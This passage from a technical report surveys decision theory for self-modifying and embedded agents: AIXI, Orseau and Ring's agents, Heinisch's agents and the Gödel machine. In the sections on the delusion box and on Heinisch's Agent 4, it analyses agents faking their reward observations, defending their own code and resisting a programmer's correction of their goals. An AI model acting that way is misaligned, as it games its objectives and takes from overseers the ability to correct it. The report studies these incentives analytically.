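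A computable approximation to AIXI has less trouble here, because a hypothesis can contain a program like the approximation. But the formula still can't represent the hypothesis "after this, I will always pick left". Every hypothesis leaves the agent's actions unspecified, and the formula selects the later ones with "max". This amounts to assuming that, after any sequence of events, the agent will take the best action according to ξ, updated on the whole history.

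AIXI can still represent many kinds of damage. It can represent a broken camera as an environment whose observations turn to noise after a certain event, and a jammed arm as one whose percepts no longer depend on the command. It can even represent the end of all observations, because its hypotheses may assign probabilities that add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability that the percepts stop. AIXI counts no reward after that, which is equivalent to a reward of 0 at every remaining step. This is the worst possible outcome if rewards range from 0 to 1, but the best if they range from −1 to 0, in which case AIXI would try to bring it about.

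AIXI can't directly represent a change in how it turns histories into actions. Its formula therefore gives the damaging action in the prize example a value of 10, as naive recursion does, when the true value is 6. More experience with signals and prizes doesn't help, because the error isn't in ξ.

### The anvil problem

The best-known illustration of this is the anvil problem. A robot runs an approximation to AIXI on a computer in its body and finds that it can drop an anvil on that computer. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that such an agent would eventually drop the anvil to find out what happened. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue from 2014, a character called Rob B makes Yudkowsky's case to Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI.

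Whether the robot drops the anvil depends on what it expects to observe afterwards. Suppose it expects a reward of 10 if it leaves the anvil alone. If it drops the anvil and its percepts continue, it will get the 10 plus 1 for the scrap metal. If its percepts stop, it will get nothing. If it assigns probability q to their stopping, dropping the anvil has an expected reward of 11(1 − q), which exceeds 10 when q is below 1/11, or about 9%.

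The agent may well have seen anvils crush other machines, and it may have learned that its observations come from a camera wired to the computer. Both facts would raise q. But all of its percepts so far arrived while the computer was intact, so the hypotheses that its percepts will stop and that they will continue fit its past equally well. The one with the shorter program gets more weight. Nobody has proved that AIXI would destroy itself in this situation, or that it would learn not to.

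AIXI can at least represent death as an end to its percepts, but a fault that leaves the percepts running is harder for it to represent. Nate Soares argued that if a cosmic ray might corrupt the robot's memory and make it choose badly from then on, the agent would not pay a penny for shielding. Even if it discovered that the memory's contents match its own calculations, its formula would still assume that the calculations will go on correctly whatever happens to the memory.

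### An agent that thinks its actions do nothing

Paul Christiano thought that a physical version of AIXI would go wrong in a stranger way. In *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011), he imagined an approximate AIXI running in an indestructible box, with an input wire and an output wire. The universe outside follows simple laws, and the agent can work them out. Two models then fit its experience:

- In Model 1, the agent's chosen actions set the voltage on the output wire, and physics determines everything else.
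- In Model 2, physics determines everything, including the voltage on the output wire, and the chosen actions have no effect.

Both models make perfect predictions, because the agent's computer is a physical object and the laws of physics already imply what it will output. However, Model 1 needs extra code to find the output wire and replace its voltage with the agent's action. Christiano estimated the length of this code at 10,000 bits, which he considered optimistic. That difference would make Model 2 more probable by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

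Model 2 can't guide the agent's choices, since it predicts the same reward whatever the agent does. With only Models 1 and 2, the agent would act on Model 1 and behave normally, but there are many models in between. In Christiano's example, physics determines everything unless the agent outputs a certain string of 19 digits, which brings a large reward. This model needs far fewer than 10,000 extra bits, so it outweighs Model 1. The agent tries the string, doesn't get the reward, and then acts on the next model of the same kind.

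One commenter objected that for every model in which a string brings a reward, there is another of equal length in which it brings a penalty, so the two should cancel. Christiano had already called it outlandishly unlikely that all such models would cancel. Another objection is that AIXI gets its actions as free input, as the double bar in its definition indicates, so a model that reads them can be much shorter than one that has to work them out from physics. For example, if the output wire leads to a device that copies each action back to the agent, the program "repeat the last action" is tiny. This objection is strong when the agent knows only a small part of the world. It is weaker in Christiano's case, where the agent needs a full physical model anyway to explain its percepts and can get its own outputs from that model without making it longer.

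His argument works only for approximations, because no hypothesis can contain exact AIXI. An approximation's conclusion depends on how it approximates AIXI. Christiano noted that an approximation can't simulate a universe that includes itself, so it could check Model 2 against only a few of its outputs but could easily check Model 1 against nearly all of them. This might keep it favoring Model 1. But he didn't think anyone should rely on an agent's failure to realize something, and he expected that an agent able to observe its own hardware would probably end up with Model 2.

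Model 2 also shows that a better predictive model wouldn't fix AIXI's formula. Model 2 includes the agent's computer, so it can represent damage to that computer and predict the bad choices that would follow. But the formula never uses this prediction to determine the agent's later actions. Instead, it maximizes over actions that have no effect in Model 2.

### Games that depend on the agent's code

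Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, devised a game in 2014 to show that an embodied AIXI could fail even when nothing threatened to damage it. He used AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation of AIXI, which limits the programs it considers to length l and running time t. In the game, a robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1 and meets Omega, whose cargo is worth $100. Omega will trade, but it can't simulate Rob and doesn't trust him. It inspects the first eight registers of Rob's computer and drops its cargo only if they contain a simple program that will make Rob drop his own cargo on the next turn and do nothing else.

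A short, fixed program wins the $100 every time, but AIXItl never does, however long it trains, because it controls only the register that holds its output. It has no action that rewrites the other registers, which contain AIXItl itself.

One reply to Soares was that AIXItl could win if its actions were whole programs. A wrapper would save a backup of the machine, run whatever program AIXItl wrote, and then restore the backup. AIXItl could then satisfy Omega without knowing that it had replaced itself for a turn. This works only because the designer has made self-modification an ordinary action that is always undone afterward. AIXItl would not control the backup or know that anything depended on it. Without the backup, an agent that could write to its own registers would probably disable itself before learning what they did.

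Soares also proposed a game that depends only on heat, to answer the objection that the previous game is unfair because few situations in life depend on the exact contents of someone's brain. In the version that Wyeth (2025) discusses in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, a box holds ten prizes. The agent may take one, or all ten if it solves a problem that requires a huge amount of computation. But the box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent heats up, so the agent should take one prize and avoid thinking hard. AIXItl runs through its enormous list of programs at every step, so it heats up whatever it decides.

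Wyeth doesn't find this example convincing. If an approximate AIXI can choose which calculations to run, he argues, it will learn that some of them produce heat. If it can't choose, it can still predict that it will get hot, but it has no way to solve the problem. He proposes a harder version in which the heat makes the agent's hardware take actions it didn't intend. AIXI wouldn't learn to expect this, because it plans its decisions and doesn't predict them. He writes that for AIXI, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Levi's slogan was about the present choice, but here it applies to every choice the agent will make.

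### Damage as an override

AIXI's defenders have a better reply to all of these cases. AIXI can't represent a fault in its own calculations, but it can represent an environment that overrides its commands. In the prize example, it could consider the hypothesis that the arm will go left after the damaging action, whatever AIXI commands. Under that hypothesis, the formula gives the action its true value of 6, as it does when the arm really is jammed.

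This works for any later behavior that a program can describe, including learning badly. The hypothesis predicts what the damaged machine will do, and AIXI scores the result with its present model. This is sophisticated recursion, with the later self treated as part of the environment. If AIXI gives the override hypothesis a probability of q, it values the damaging action at 10 − 4q, which is the correct value for a risk of q, and refuses the action once q exceeds 1/4.

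The difficulty is how q could get that high. AIXI learns about a jammed arm by comparing the commands it has sent with the movements it sees. A damaged computer leaves no such mismatch:

| Fault | Command sound AIXI would choose | Command on record | Movement observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed arm | Right | Right | Left |
| Damaged computer | Right | Left | Left |

The damaged computer sent the command "left", and the arm moved left. If an engineer then repairs the computer, AIXI will treat the poor choices it made while damaged as if someone else had made them. Its hypotheses take its actions as given, so the choices themselves give it no evidence about how the world works.

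Wyeth illustrates this with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Suppose a visit is worth 5 if all goes well, but on 30% of visits the radiation corrupts a command, which lowers the value by 20. A visit is then worth 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −1 on average, so the robot should stay out, but AIXI values every visit at 5.

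To deal with this, Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant, which Wyeth now calls hardened AIXI, that ignores its record of past actions. At every step, it uses its percepts to work out what AIXI would have done at each earlier step, and it treats the result as its true history. In the table, it compares the first command with the movement and finds a mismatch for both faults. The robot can now learn that its commands go wrong 30% of the time in certain rooms, and it will value a visit at −1.

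Wyeth proved a precise version of this. Let f give the probability that each action reaches the world, given the action the agent intends and what has happened so far. When f corrupts hardened AIXI's outputs in some environment, each sequence of percepts is as probable as it would be for an undisturbed AIXI in a larger environment that includes f. The two agents therefore earn the same expected reward. If f is computable, the larger environment is among AIXI's hypotheses. With a fault that always swapped "left" and "right", hardened AIXI could learn to command "left" to go right.

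The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will discover f in time. To identify a fault, the agent has to see what its body did, through a camera or a mirror, and correctly reconstruct the actions it intended. A real machine can only approximate AIXI, so it would also find mismatches wherever its earlier reasoning had been worse than its present reasoning. It might conclude that more computing power protects it from corruption, but Wyeth couldn't establish whether it would.

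Upgrades are harder to handle as overrides. A short program can predict a machine that always picks left, but a hypothesis that predicts the choices of a much more capable machine would have to carry out that machine's reasoning.

### When the first damage is permanent

Hardened AIXI learns from damage that it recovers from. An agent that has never been damaged has no mismatches to learn from, and if its first accident is permanent, anything it learns from the accident can no longer help it. In the prize example, an agent that starts with q at 10% values the damaging action at 9.6 and takes it. After that it always goes left, whatever it has learned.

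In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia suggests training the agent with harmless faults. For example, an engineer could hold a magnet to one of its fuses, and the agent would see its right arm slow down. After many such experiments, it would learn a correct model of its hardware. Rob replies that some dangers give no warning. If an agent's job is to cure cancer, engineers can punish it for going near a cliff, but an agent that rescues mountain climbers has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement is fatal.

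The training could still protect the agent from an accident it had never experienced, because AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs. After a few experiments, the shortest description of the results might be a list of entries such as "a magnet on this fuse slows the right arm". After hundreds of varied experiments, a physical account of the circuits would take fewer bits than the list. That account would also imply that dropping an anvil on the circuits permanently overrides the agent's commands. Wyeth expects hardened AIXI to conclude this if engineers first teach it about the outside world and tamper with its hardware without destroying it. He argues for this but has not proved it, and his argument requires a very good approximation to AIXI.

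Any agent that learns from experience can fall into a trap it had no reason to suspect, so part of this problem is not specific to self-modification. But AIXI needs more evidence than an agent that can represent its own machinery does. A person who has seen head injuries in others can infer what a blow would do to her own judgment. AIXI can learn from other robots that a blow to the computer ruins a robot's choices, but to apply this to itself, it also needs evidence that its own commands can fail in the same way. Only hardened AIXI can get that evidence from faults in its own reasoning.

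### Planning to a moving horizon

AIXI can mispredict its later choices even when nothing damages it. The formula above adds up rewards to a fixed final step m, which the designer chooses in advance. An agent that will run indefinitely has no natural final step, so a designer might let it plan a certain distance ahead of its current step. At step k it plans up to step m(k), and at the next step it plans up to m(k + 1). But the calculation at step k assumes that the agent will still plan up to m(k) when it makes its later choices.

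Suppose an agent has one item to sell. The price is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third, and it keeps rising toward 1. The agent looks only one step ahead. At the first step it can sell for 1/2 or wait and sell for 2/3, so it waits. At the second step the next price is 3/4, so it waits again. It never sells, although at every step it plans to sell at the next. An agent with a fixed final step of 100 would wait until then and sell for 100/101. With no final step and a discount factor of 0.9, it would sell at the third step, as it had planned from the start.

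Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, gave a general condition for avoiding such reversals. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. Its plans stay consistent in every environment only if, for each k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for every t from k onward

The weights may change as the agent gets older, but they must all change in the same proportion. Strotz's result covers the special case in which the weight depends only on how far away the reward is. A fixed final step meets the condition because the weights of the remaining steps never change. A moving horizon violates it because the reward just beyond m(k) has a weight of 0 at step k and 1 once the horizon has moved past it.

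Lattimore and Hutter also showed that an agent with inconsistent weights can still plan sensibly if it knows what its later weights will be. They treated the agent at each step as a separate player in a game and proved that there is a policy no player would want to depart from, given what the later players will do. In the selling example, the agent should wait if it will sell at the next step and sell now if it won't. Selling at every odd step, if the agent still owns the item, satisfies this rule and brings in 1/2. Selling at every even step also satisfies it and brings in 2/3. The rule allows both policies because there is no last step from which to work backward.

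## Planners that anticipate a changed self, 2011–2012

AIXI can learn about faults in its own reasoning only by treating them as interference with its commands. In 2011 and 2012, the AI researchers Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring tried the more direct approach of making the agent's program part of the environment, so that the agent could predict changes to the program as it predicts other events. The pair won a theory prize at the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence and an award for the best idea at the 2012 conference (Muehlhauser 2013, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*).

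### Putting the agent's code in the environment

The agent that Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, described in 2011 is a piece of code. An infinitely fast computer outside the world runs it. At each step the code outputs an action and proposes the code to run at the next step. The environment then returns an observation o and the code c that will actually run next, which may be the proposed version, a damaged one or something else entirely. Without the weights that their equation gives to later steps, the value of an action a after a history h is

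v(h, a) = Σ over o and c of ρ(o, c | h, a) · [ u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′)) ]

Here h′ is the history extended by a, o and c, and c(h′) is the action that the new code will output, which replaces the maximum over actions in the standard recursion. The ρ and u belong to the current code, so the planner evaluates the later code's actions using its present model and goals. This method, called sophisticated recursion, works whether the new code has different goals, a different model or a fault in the way it turns calculations into actions. In the prize example, it gives the damaging action its true value of 6.

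Each observation includes the agent's new code, so damage to its computer shows up in its observations, where AIXI would never see it. After a repair, the agent can use this record to learn which events tend to corrupt its code.

### The Simpleton Gambit

An agent that predicts changes to its code may still want some of them. In another 2011 paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, Orseau and Ring described an offer they called the Simpleton Gambit. The agent gets the highest possible utility from now on if it turns itself into a simpleton, a program that takes the same default action forever. According to the *Simpleton Gambit* entry in the reference pages of LessWrong, an online forum, a utility maximizer should accept because no other choice could give it more utility.

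The bribe has to suit the agent. Ring and Orseau compare four kinds:

- A reinforcement-learning agent maximizes a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation.
- A goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when it reaches its goal, and the value halves with each step of delay.
- A prediction-seeking agent gets utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can.

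By these definitions, the reinforcement learner would agree to become a simpleton in return for an endless reward of 1, and the goal seeker would agree if it reached its goal at the next step. The knowledge seeker would accept if the simpleton would receive the most informative observations possible. The prediction seeker's choice depends on whether anything still makes predictions on its behalf after the change. Ring and Orseau also define a survival agent, which gets utility only while it keeps its original code. No offer would persuade this agent to become a simpleton, because its utility would then be 0 at every later step.

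Accepting a genuine offer is therefore not a planning error. But according to LessWrong, an agent that accepts by mistake will do very badly, because it can no longer act. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step, and the simpleton will earn 1 per step if the offer is genuine and 0 if it is false. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the offer being genuine. Sophisticated recursion values acceptance at p per step, so the agent accepts only if p is above 0.6. A naive planner assumes that it would go back to earning 0.6 if the offer turned out to be false, so it values acceptance at p + 0.6(1 − p). This is more than 0.6 for any p above 0, so the naive planner would accept even if p were one in a million.

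### Survival as a means to other goals

Ring and Orseau imagine a delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. A reinforcement learner can use the box to set its reward to 1 at every step. Let P be the probability that the agent has such a box, and r the average reward it would earn if it had the box but didn't use it. Using the box is worth more than P per step, while leaving it alone is worth less than P·r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is 2/3 when r is 0.5.

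A goal seeker will use the box at an even lower P if it can fake success faster than it can achieve it. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking the right observations takes three, the box is worth more than P/2³, compared with at most 1/2¹⁰ without it, so the agent will use the box if P is above 1/128. A prediction seeker will use it to make its observations predictable. The knowledge seeker mostly leaves the box alone, since observations it wrote itself can't teach it about the world outside.

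Ring and Orseau then consider what happens when the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. For the reinforcement learner, they analyze a case where the only other possible code is a simpleton that always sets the reward to 0. The agent can use the delusion box to get a reward of 1 as long as it keeps its own code, and it gets less if it loses that code. Its utility is then the same as the survival agent's at every step, so the two agents have the same best policy. Ring and Orseau infer that real reinforcement learners with access to a delusion box could, under reasonable circumstances, behave exactly like survival agents.

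This inference depends on what the simpleton does. A simpleton that always set the reward to 1 would serve the reinforcement learner as well as its present code does, so the agent would have no reason to defend itself. Ring and Orseau present most of their results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems. Their equation does establish that an agent will protect its code to the extent that its present goals depend on what the code will do.

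Ring and Orseau's other agents have to weigh survival against other aims. When goal seekers and prediction seekers use the box, it replaces their real observations with false ones, so they can no longer see threats to their code. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal seeker might first find safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The knowledge seeker also protects its code, since it must choose intelligently to keep learning, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal.

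Even the survival agent can be too cautious. In one of Ring and Orseau's environments, a certain action deletes the agent's code for one step, and then the environment restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes the action again, so it won't find out if the danger later disappears.

### Hibbard's Proposition 4

Hibbard's Proposition 4 (2012) establishes that an agent that can choose to change its own policy has an optimal policy that never modifies itself. As Heinisch describes the setting, the agent starts with the policy of always acting optimally and adopts a new policy only if it is strictly better. No policy is strictly better than an optimal one, so the agent keeps the policy it has.

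Everitt and colleagues point out that the proposition shows only that such a policy exists, while their own theorem covers every optimal policy. An agent without Hibbard's restriction might switch to another policy it considers equally good. The reasoning also can't extend to modifications with benefits of their own, as in the prize example, where a payment of 5 makes it optimal for the agent to damage its model.

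### Memory that the environment can alter

Ring and Orseau's agents can lose their code but keep a perfect record of the past. Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) removes this assumption by making the agent's memory part of the environment, which can then change it. As a result, in certain environments only an agent that acts truly at random can be optimal.

Suppose an agent has to press a left button once and a right button once, in either order, but the environment erases its memory after the first press. The agent's memory is the same both times, so any fixed rule will make it press the same button twice and fail. If the agent tosses a coin each time, it succeeds half the time.

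An agent whose memory can change must also consider how it came to have its current memory. Orseau and Ring assign probabilities to memory states by adapting the kind of prior that AIXI uses, which favors short programs. In the prize example, suppose the agent remembers that the signal pointed left, but there was a 10% chance that the environment would overwrite the record with "left" whatever the signal was. The probability that the signal pointed left and the record was not overwritten is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that the record was forged is 0.1. The prize is on the left with probability 0.9 if the record is genuine and 0.5 if it is forged, so the overall probability is (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5)/0.55, or about 83%.

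This calculation relies on the 10% figure, which the agent must have learned at some point and stored in the same memory. Orseau and Ring found that it is difficult to guarantee that memories are trustworthy, even with infinite computing power. The standard recursion assumes they are, because it evaluates every choice given the history.

### Agents computed by their environment

An agent whose code and memory are part of the world can still have an unrealistic advantage if an outside computer runs the code. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) set out to remove this advantage too. They started from two standards for judging agents. Shane Legg's measure of intelligence scores a policy by the reward it earns across computable environments, weighting simpler ones more heavily. AIXI gets the highest score, although it would compute forever without taking an action. Stuart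 Russell's bounded optimality compares only the programs that a given computer can run in the time available.

Orseau and Ring combined these standards into a definition of the best self-modifying program under fixed limits on time and memory. At each step the program outputs an action and the next version of itself. They then moved the program's code and memory into the environment, which receives the proposed next version and determines the actual one. Finally, they let the environment do the computing as well. The value of what has happened before step t is then

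V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ over πₜ of ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [ γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) ]

Here πₜ is the state of the agent's part of the world at step t, and γₜ is the weight of that step. The formula contains no separate actions and no maximum over actions, because the laws of the environment determine what the agent computes and does. The only maximum is over π₁, the initial program, which must be no longer than its programmers are prepared to write.

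This definition handles damage correctly because it scores each program by what will actually happen. But this comparison happens before the program starts. Orseau and Ring say that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice. Their formula therefore lets designers compare programs, but it doesn't specify how a running program should plan.

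An embedded agent uses time and energy when it calculates the consequences of its actions, so the calculation has consequences of its own. Orseau and Ring don't require the agent to reason about this self-reference. They compute the value of each initial program and select the best, which may or may not reason about itself. Fallenstein and Soares replied in 2014 that a self-modifying agent may still run into problems of self-reference if it treats its later versions as ordinary parts of the environment.

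One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, although nothing in that square has to represent the goal of survival. Once the agent interacts with its surroundings, the boundary between them may blur, and the heart may move away from the cells where it began.

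Orseau and Ring argue that an agent whose code is part of the world can predict, for example, that humans will upgrade its code or give it new sensors. They say that AIXI cannot make such predictions even in principle, although it can treat an upgrade as an override of its commands. They say the same of the Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement.

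Putting the code in the world also means that no reinforcement learner can do as well as every other in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that identifies it by its code, always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1. The definition also requires a good model ρ of the actual universe, which Orseau and Ring acknowledge they greatly lack insight into.

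### Heinisch's three agents and a fourth

Heinisch studied what a running agent should do when its goals change. She pictured the agent's utility function displayed on a screen that may show a different function at each step. She defined three agents that respond differently to these changes, and a commenter on her post proposed a fourth.

Agent 1 scores the whole future by its present goals and acts as if it will keep them. Agent 2 scores each step by the goals it will have at that step. Agent 3 scores the whole future by the goals it will have at the end. Agent 4 predicts each later choice from the goals it will have when it makes that choice, but scores the results by its present goals.

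Heinisch tested her agents on a version of the Simpleton Gambit in which the agent's utility function changes to one that assigns maximum utility to every possible future. The changed agent is satisfied with anything, but the world may not get any better by its original goals. For example, suppose an agent has eleven steps left, including this one. If it refuses to change, it gets 0.6 at each step. If it changes, it gets 0.7 now, and the changed agent's default action is worth only 0.2 per step by the original goals.

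| Agent | Value of changing | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: present goals, assumed to last | 0.7 + 10 × 0.6 = 6.7 | 6.6 | Changes |
| 2: goals held at each step | 0.7 + 10 × 1 = 10.7 | 6.6 | Changes |
| 3: final goals | 11 × 1 = 11 | 6.6 | Changes |
| 4: later choices, present goals | 0.7 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.7 | 6.6 | Refuses |

Agent 1 gives up its future for an extra 0.1 because it expects to keep choosing well. Heinisch notes that its choice depends entirely on whether its present goals assign a value to the change itself. Agent 3 always accepts. Agent 2 accepts if the later gain is larger than the present sacrifice. If changing brought nothing now and only one step remained, it would refuse, because it would be comparing 1 with 1.2.

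The agents also differ when they can't avoid becoming a simpleton at the next step. Agent 1 continues as before and prepares for opportunities it won't use. Agent 2 considers only the present step, since every later step will get the maximum anyway. Agent 3 has no reason to prefer one action over another. Agent 4 uses its last free step to arrange things so that the simpleton's default action will do as much good as possible by Agent 4's present goals.

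Heinisch rejected Agent 1 because it makes plans that it predictably won't follow, and Agent 3 because it would seek an easily satisfied utility function whenever it could. That left Agent 2, and she invited readers to find its flaws. A commenter objected that Agent 2 would also try to acquire easily satisfied goals, and Heinisch agreed that it probably would, depending on the numbers. The discussion then turned to the game in which an agent sends A or B twice.

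The agent makes two moves, each A or B. Under its original goals, AA is worth 10, AB −1, BA 0 and BB 1, but a program swaps the values of AA and AB between the moves. Agent 4 predicts that its later self will choose B after either opening, so it opens with B and gets 1. Agent 1 opens with A and gets −1. If the whole payoff arrives after the second move, Agents 2 and 3 also open with A, but they value AB at 10 because they use the new goals.

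Agent 4 would give up as many as 9 units to stop the program from changing its payoffs, since it could then send AA and get 10 instead of 1. It would have the same incentive if the change were a correction. Heinisch mentions programmers fixing a mistake as one reason an agent's utility function might change, and Agent 4 would resist such a fix whenever the result would be worse by its present goals.

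Heinisch first thought Agent 4 was the same as Agent 2. After the commenter explained the difference, she noticed that each predicted action depends on the full history before it, so the agent has to calculate a separate prediction for every possible history. She wrote a corrected formula and said she liked it, though it was no longer really AIXI. The commenter compared Agent 4 to a set of agents, one for each utility function, that play a game against one another. Economists had modeled people with changing tastes in much the same way since Strotz and Hammond.

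The formula still needs a way to predict the later choices. Heinisch assumed AIXI could not foresee its own actions. She thought an approximation to AIXI might foresee its own if a smaller, more abstract version of the agent could predict the agent's behavior well. After many observations, an environment containing that smaller version might become one of the simplest programs that fit the agent's experience.

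### From changing goals to changing models

Agent 4's method also works when the agent's predictive model changes. The formulas below are original to this report, but Ring and Orseau's equation already contains the main idea, because the agent's later code can use a different model from the present one.

Let q(h) be the model the agent will hold after history h, and let a(h) be the action it will then take. Let W(g, h) be the utility that an earlier self with model g expects from h onward, given what the later selves will do. For now, the utility function u stays the same. Then

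a(h) = the action a that maximizes Σₒ q(h)(o | h, a) · [ u(hao) + W(q(h), hao) ]

W(g, h) = Σₒ g(o | h, a(h)) · [ u(hao) + W(g, hao) ]

and W is 0 after the last step. In the first line, the later self chooses an action using its own model. In the second, an earlier self takes that action as given and scores it with model g. If every self uses the same model and only updates it on the history, the lines combine into the standard recursion. If the goals change too, the first line uses the later self's utility function and the second uses the earlier self's.

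Backward induction solves these equations when the last step is fixed. The planner starts with the last choice, where no later choices can affect the result, and finds what the agent will do after each possible history. It scores those actions under the models of the earlier selves, then moves back one step. When it reaches a choice, it has already computed everything the choice depends on.

In this example, a robot's three selves have different models. On day 3, the robot must open the left or the right door, and a prize worth 10 is behind one of them. Today, its model gives a probability of 0.8 that the prize is behind the left door. A fault will change this to 0.3 on day 2, and another will change it to 0.6 on day 3. Neither fault is related to where the prize is. On day 2, the robot can pay 1 to bolt the left door, which will force it to open the right one. Today, it can pay 2 to throw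 the bolt away.

On day 3, the robot will open the left door if it can. On day 2, it will expect only 3 from opening that door but 7 − 1 = 6 from bolting it, so it will use the bolt. By today's model, bolting the door would yield 2 − 1 = 1 and leaving it unbolted would yield 8. Throwing the bolt away is therefore worth 8 − 2 = 6 today, and keeping it is worth 1, so the robot should throw it away.

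| Outcome | Value by today's model | Value by the day 2 model |
|---|---|---|
| Robot opens the left door | 8 | 3 |
| Robot bolts the left door and opens the right one | 1 | 6 |

The planner needs both columns. It uses the day 2 values to predict whether the robot will use the bolt, and today's values to decide whether to prevent this. If it kept only the day 2 values, it would score keeping the bolt at 6 and throwing it away at 3 − 2 = 1, so it would wrongly keep the bolt.

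At each history, the planner generally needs one value for each earlier model on the path to that history. It can ignore models on other branches, because the selves that hold them never reach that history. With two actions and two observations at each of ten steps, the agent might have to choose at any of 349,525 histories. The standard recursion computes one value for each history. If the model changes at every step, sophisticated recursion needs 3,029,220 values for the earlier selves, about nine times as many. For comparison, planning one step further ahead makes either calculation about four times as long.

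These equations assume that the history determines the later model. If damage can go unrecorded in the history, the planner has to consider a separate branch for each model the agent might have. Ring and Orseau's equation does this by including the new code in each observation.

### What the planner has to know

The planner must know how actions and events will change its model, and small errors can matter. In the door example, if the second fault changed the probability to 0.4 instead of 0.6, the robot would open the right door on day 3 even without the bolt. It would have no reason to use the bolt on day 2, and throwing it away today would waste 2 units.

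To predict a later choice, the planner must know both the model and the decision procedure that its later self will use. Suppose that on day 2 the robot will plan by naive recursion. Using its model for that day, it will expect to open the right door on day 3 and get 7, so it won't pay 1 for the bolt. On day 3 it will open the left door instead. By today's model this is worth 8, and the robot can get it without paying to throw the bolt away.

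The procedure includes how the later self breaks ties. In the prize example, a later agent that took the signal for noise would value both sides at 5. The intact agent would score the later agent's pick at 9 if the later agent broke the tie by following the signal, 5 if it always went left, and 1 if it always went against the signal. The later agent's model and goals are the same in all three cases.

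The planner also needs enough computing power to work out what its later selves will do. If a later self still plans, the planner has to carry out that self's calculation for every history in which that self might choose. Backward induction avoids repeating work across these calculations, but it needs a fixed last step. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner has no fixed last step, because it looks the same number of steps ahead each time it chooses. To predict its next choice, it has to run a calculation that reaches one step further into the future. That calculation depends on another that reaches further still, so the process never ends.

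A planner often builds a successor so that the successor can run longer calculations than the planner can. A planner with limited computing power therefore cannot reproduce the successor's full calculation, even if it has the successor's exact code.

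## Reasoning about a successor that cannot be simulated, 2003–2016

Even a successor no more powerful than the planner can take too long to simulate. Suppose a robot has an hour to decide whether to hand control to a successor that will make a thousand decisions, each after an hour of calculation on the same kind of computer. Running the successor's program in advance would take a thousand hours. If each successor first simulates its own successor, the simulation never reaches a decision.

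Unlimited computing power would not remove the problem. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have each other's code. If the first chooses heads, the second can predict this and choose tails, but the first could have predicted that and chosen tails too. Whatever they choose, one player loses, and would have chosen differently if it had predicted the other's choice correctly. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, both go into an infinite loop.

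A planner can still know something about a program without running it. For example, a short proof can show that a sorting program puts any list it receives in order. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) use the name Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for reliable reasoning about successors that may be far more intelligent than the reasoner. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), an agent must think about such successors abstractly, because an agent that could predict their actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. Expected-utility planning in its usual form doesn't respect this principle, because both naive and sophisticated recursion need the successor's action after every possible history.

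Much of the early work therefore studied agents that prove theorems about their successors. MIRI's researchers doubted that real agents would rely entirely on proofs, but considered formal proof the best available model of abstract reasoning.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the best-known agent of this kind, which he describes in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The agent is a program with two parts. One part deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs that a change to the program would be useful. A change can replace anything in the program, including the proof searcher.

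The searcher works from axioms that describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what the initial program is, what the designer assumes about the environment, and how to calculate utility. The utility takes into account the time that the machine spends computing. Before running a rewrite at time t, the machine must prove what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

expected utility of switching to the new program at t > expected utility of continuing with the present one

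The machine can prove that the left side is larger without calculating either side. This may be easy if, for example, a rewrite would double the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install. The machine can therefore approve a program without working out its later outputs.

Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that waiting for a later rewrite would not be better. The right side of the target theorem includes every rewrite that the present searcher would find later. If waiting for one of those were better, the theorem would be false, and a machine with reliable axioms could not prove it.

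This kind of optimality depends on the proof searcher. Suppose the machine finds a rewrite that would bring its total utility to 110, and a better one would bring it to 150. If the searcher would find the better one tomorrow, waiting might be worth 149, so the machine won't adopt the first. If the searcher would need most of the machine's lifetime, waiting might be worth only 105, so the first rewrite counts as globally optimal.

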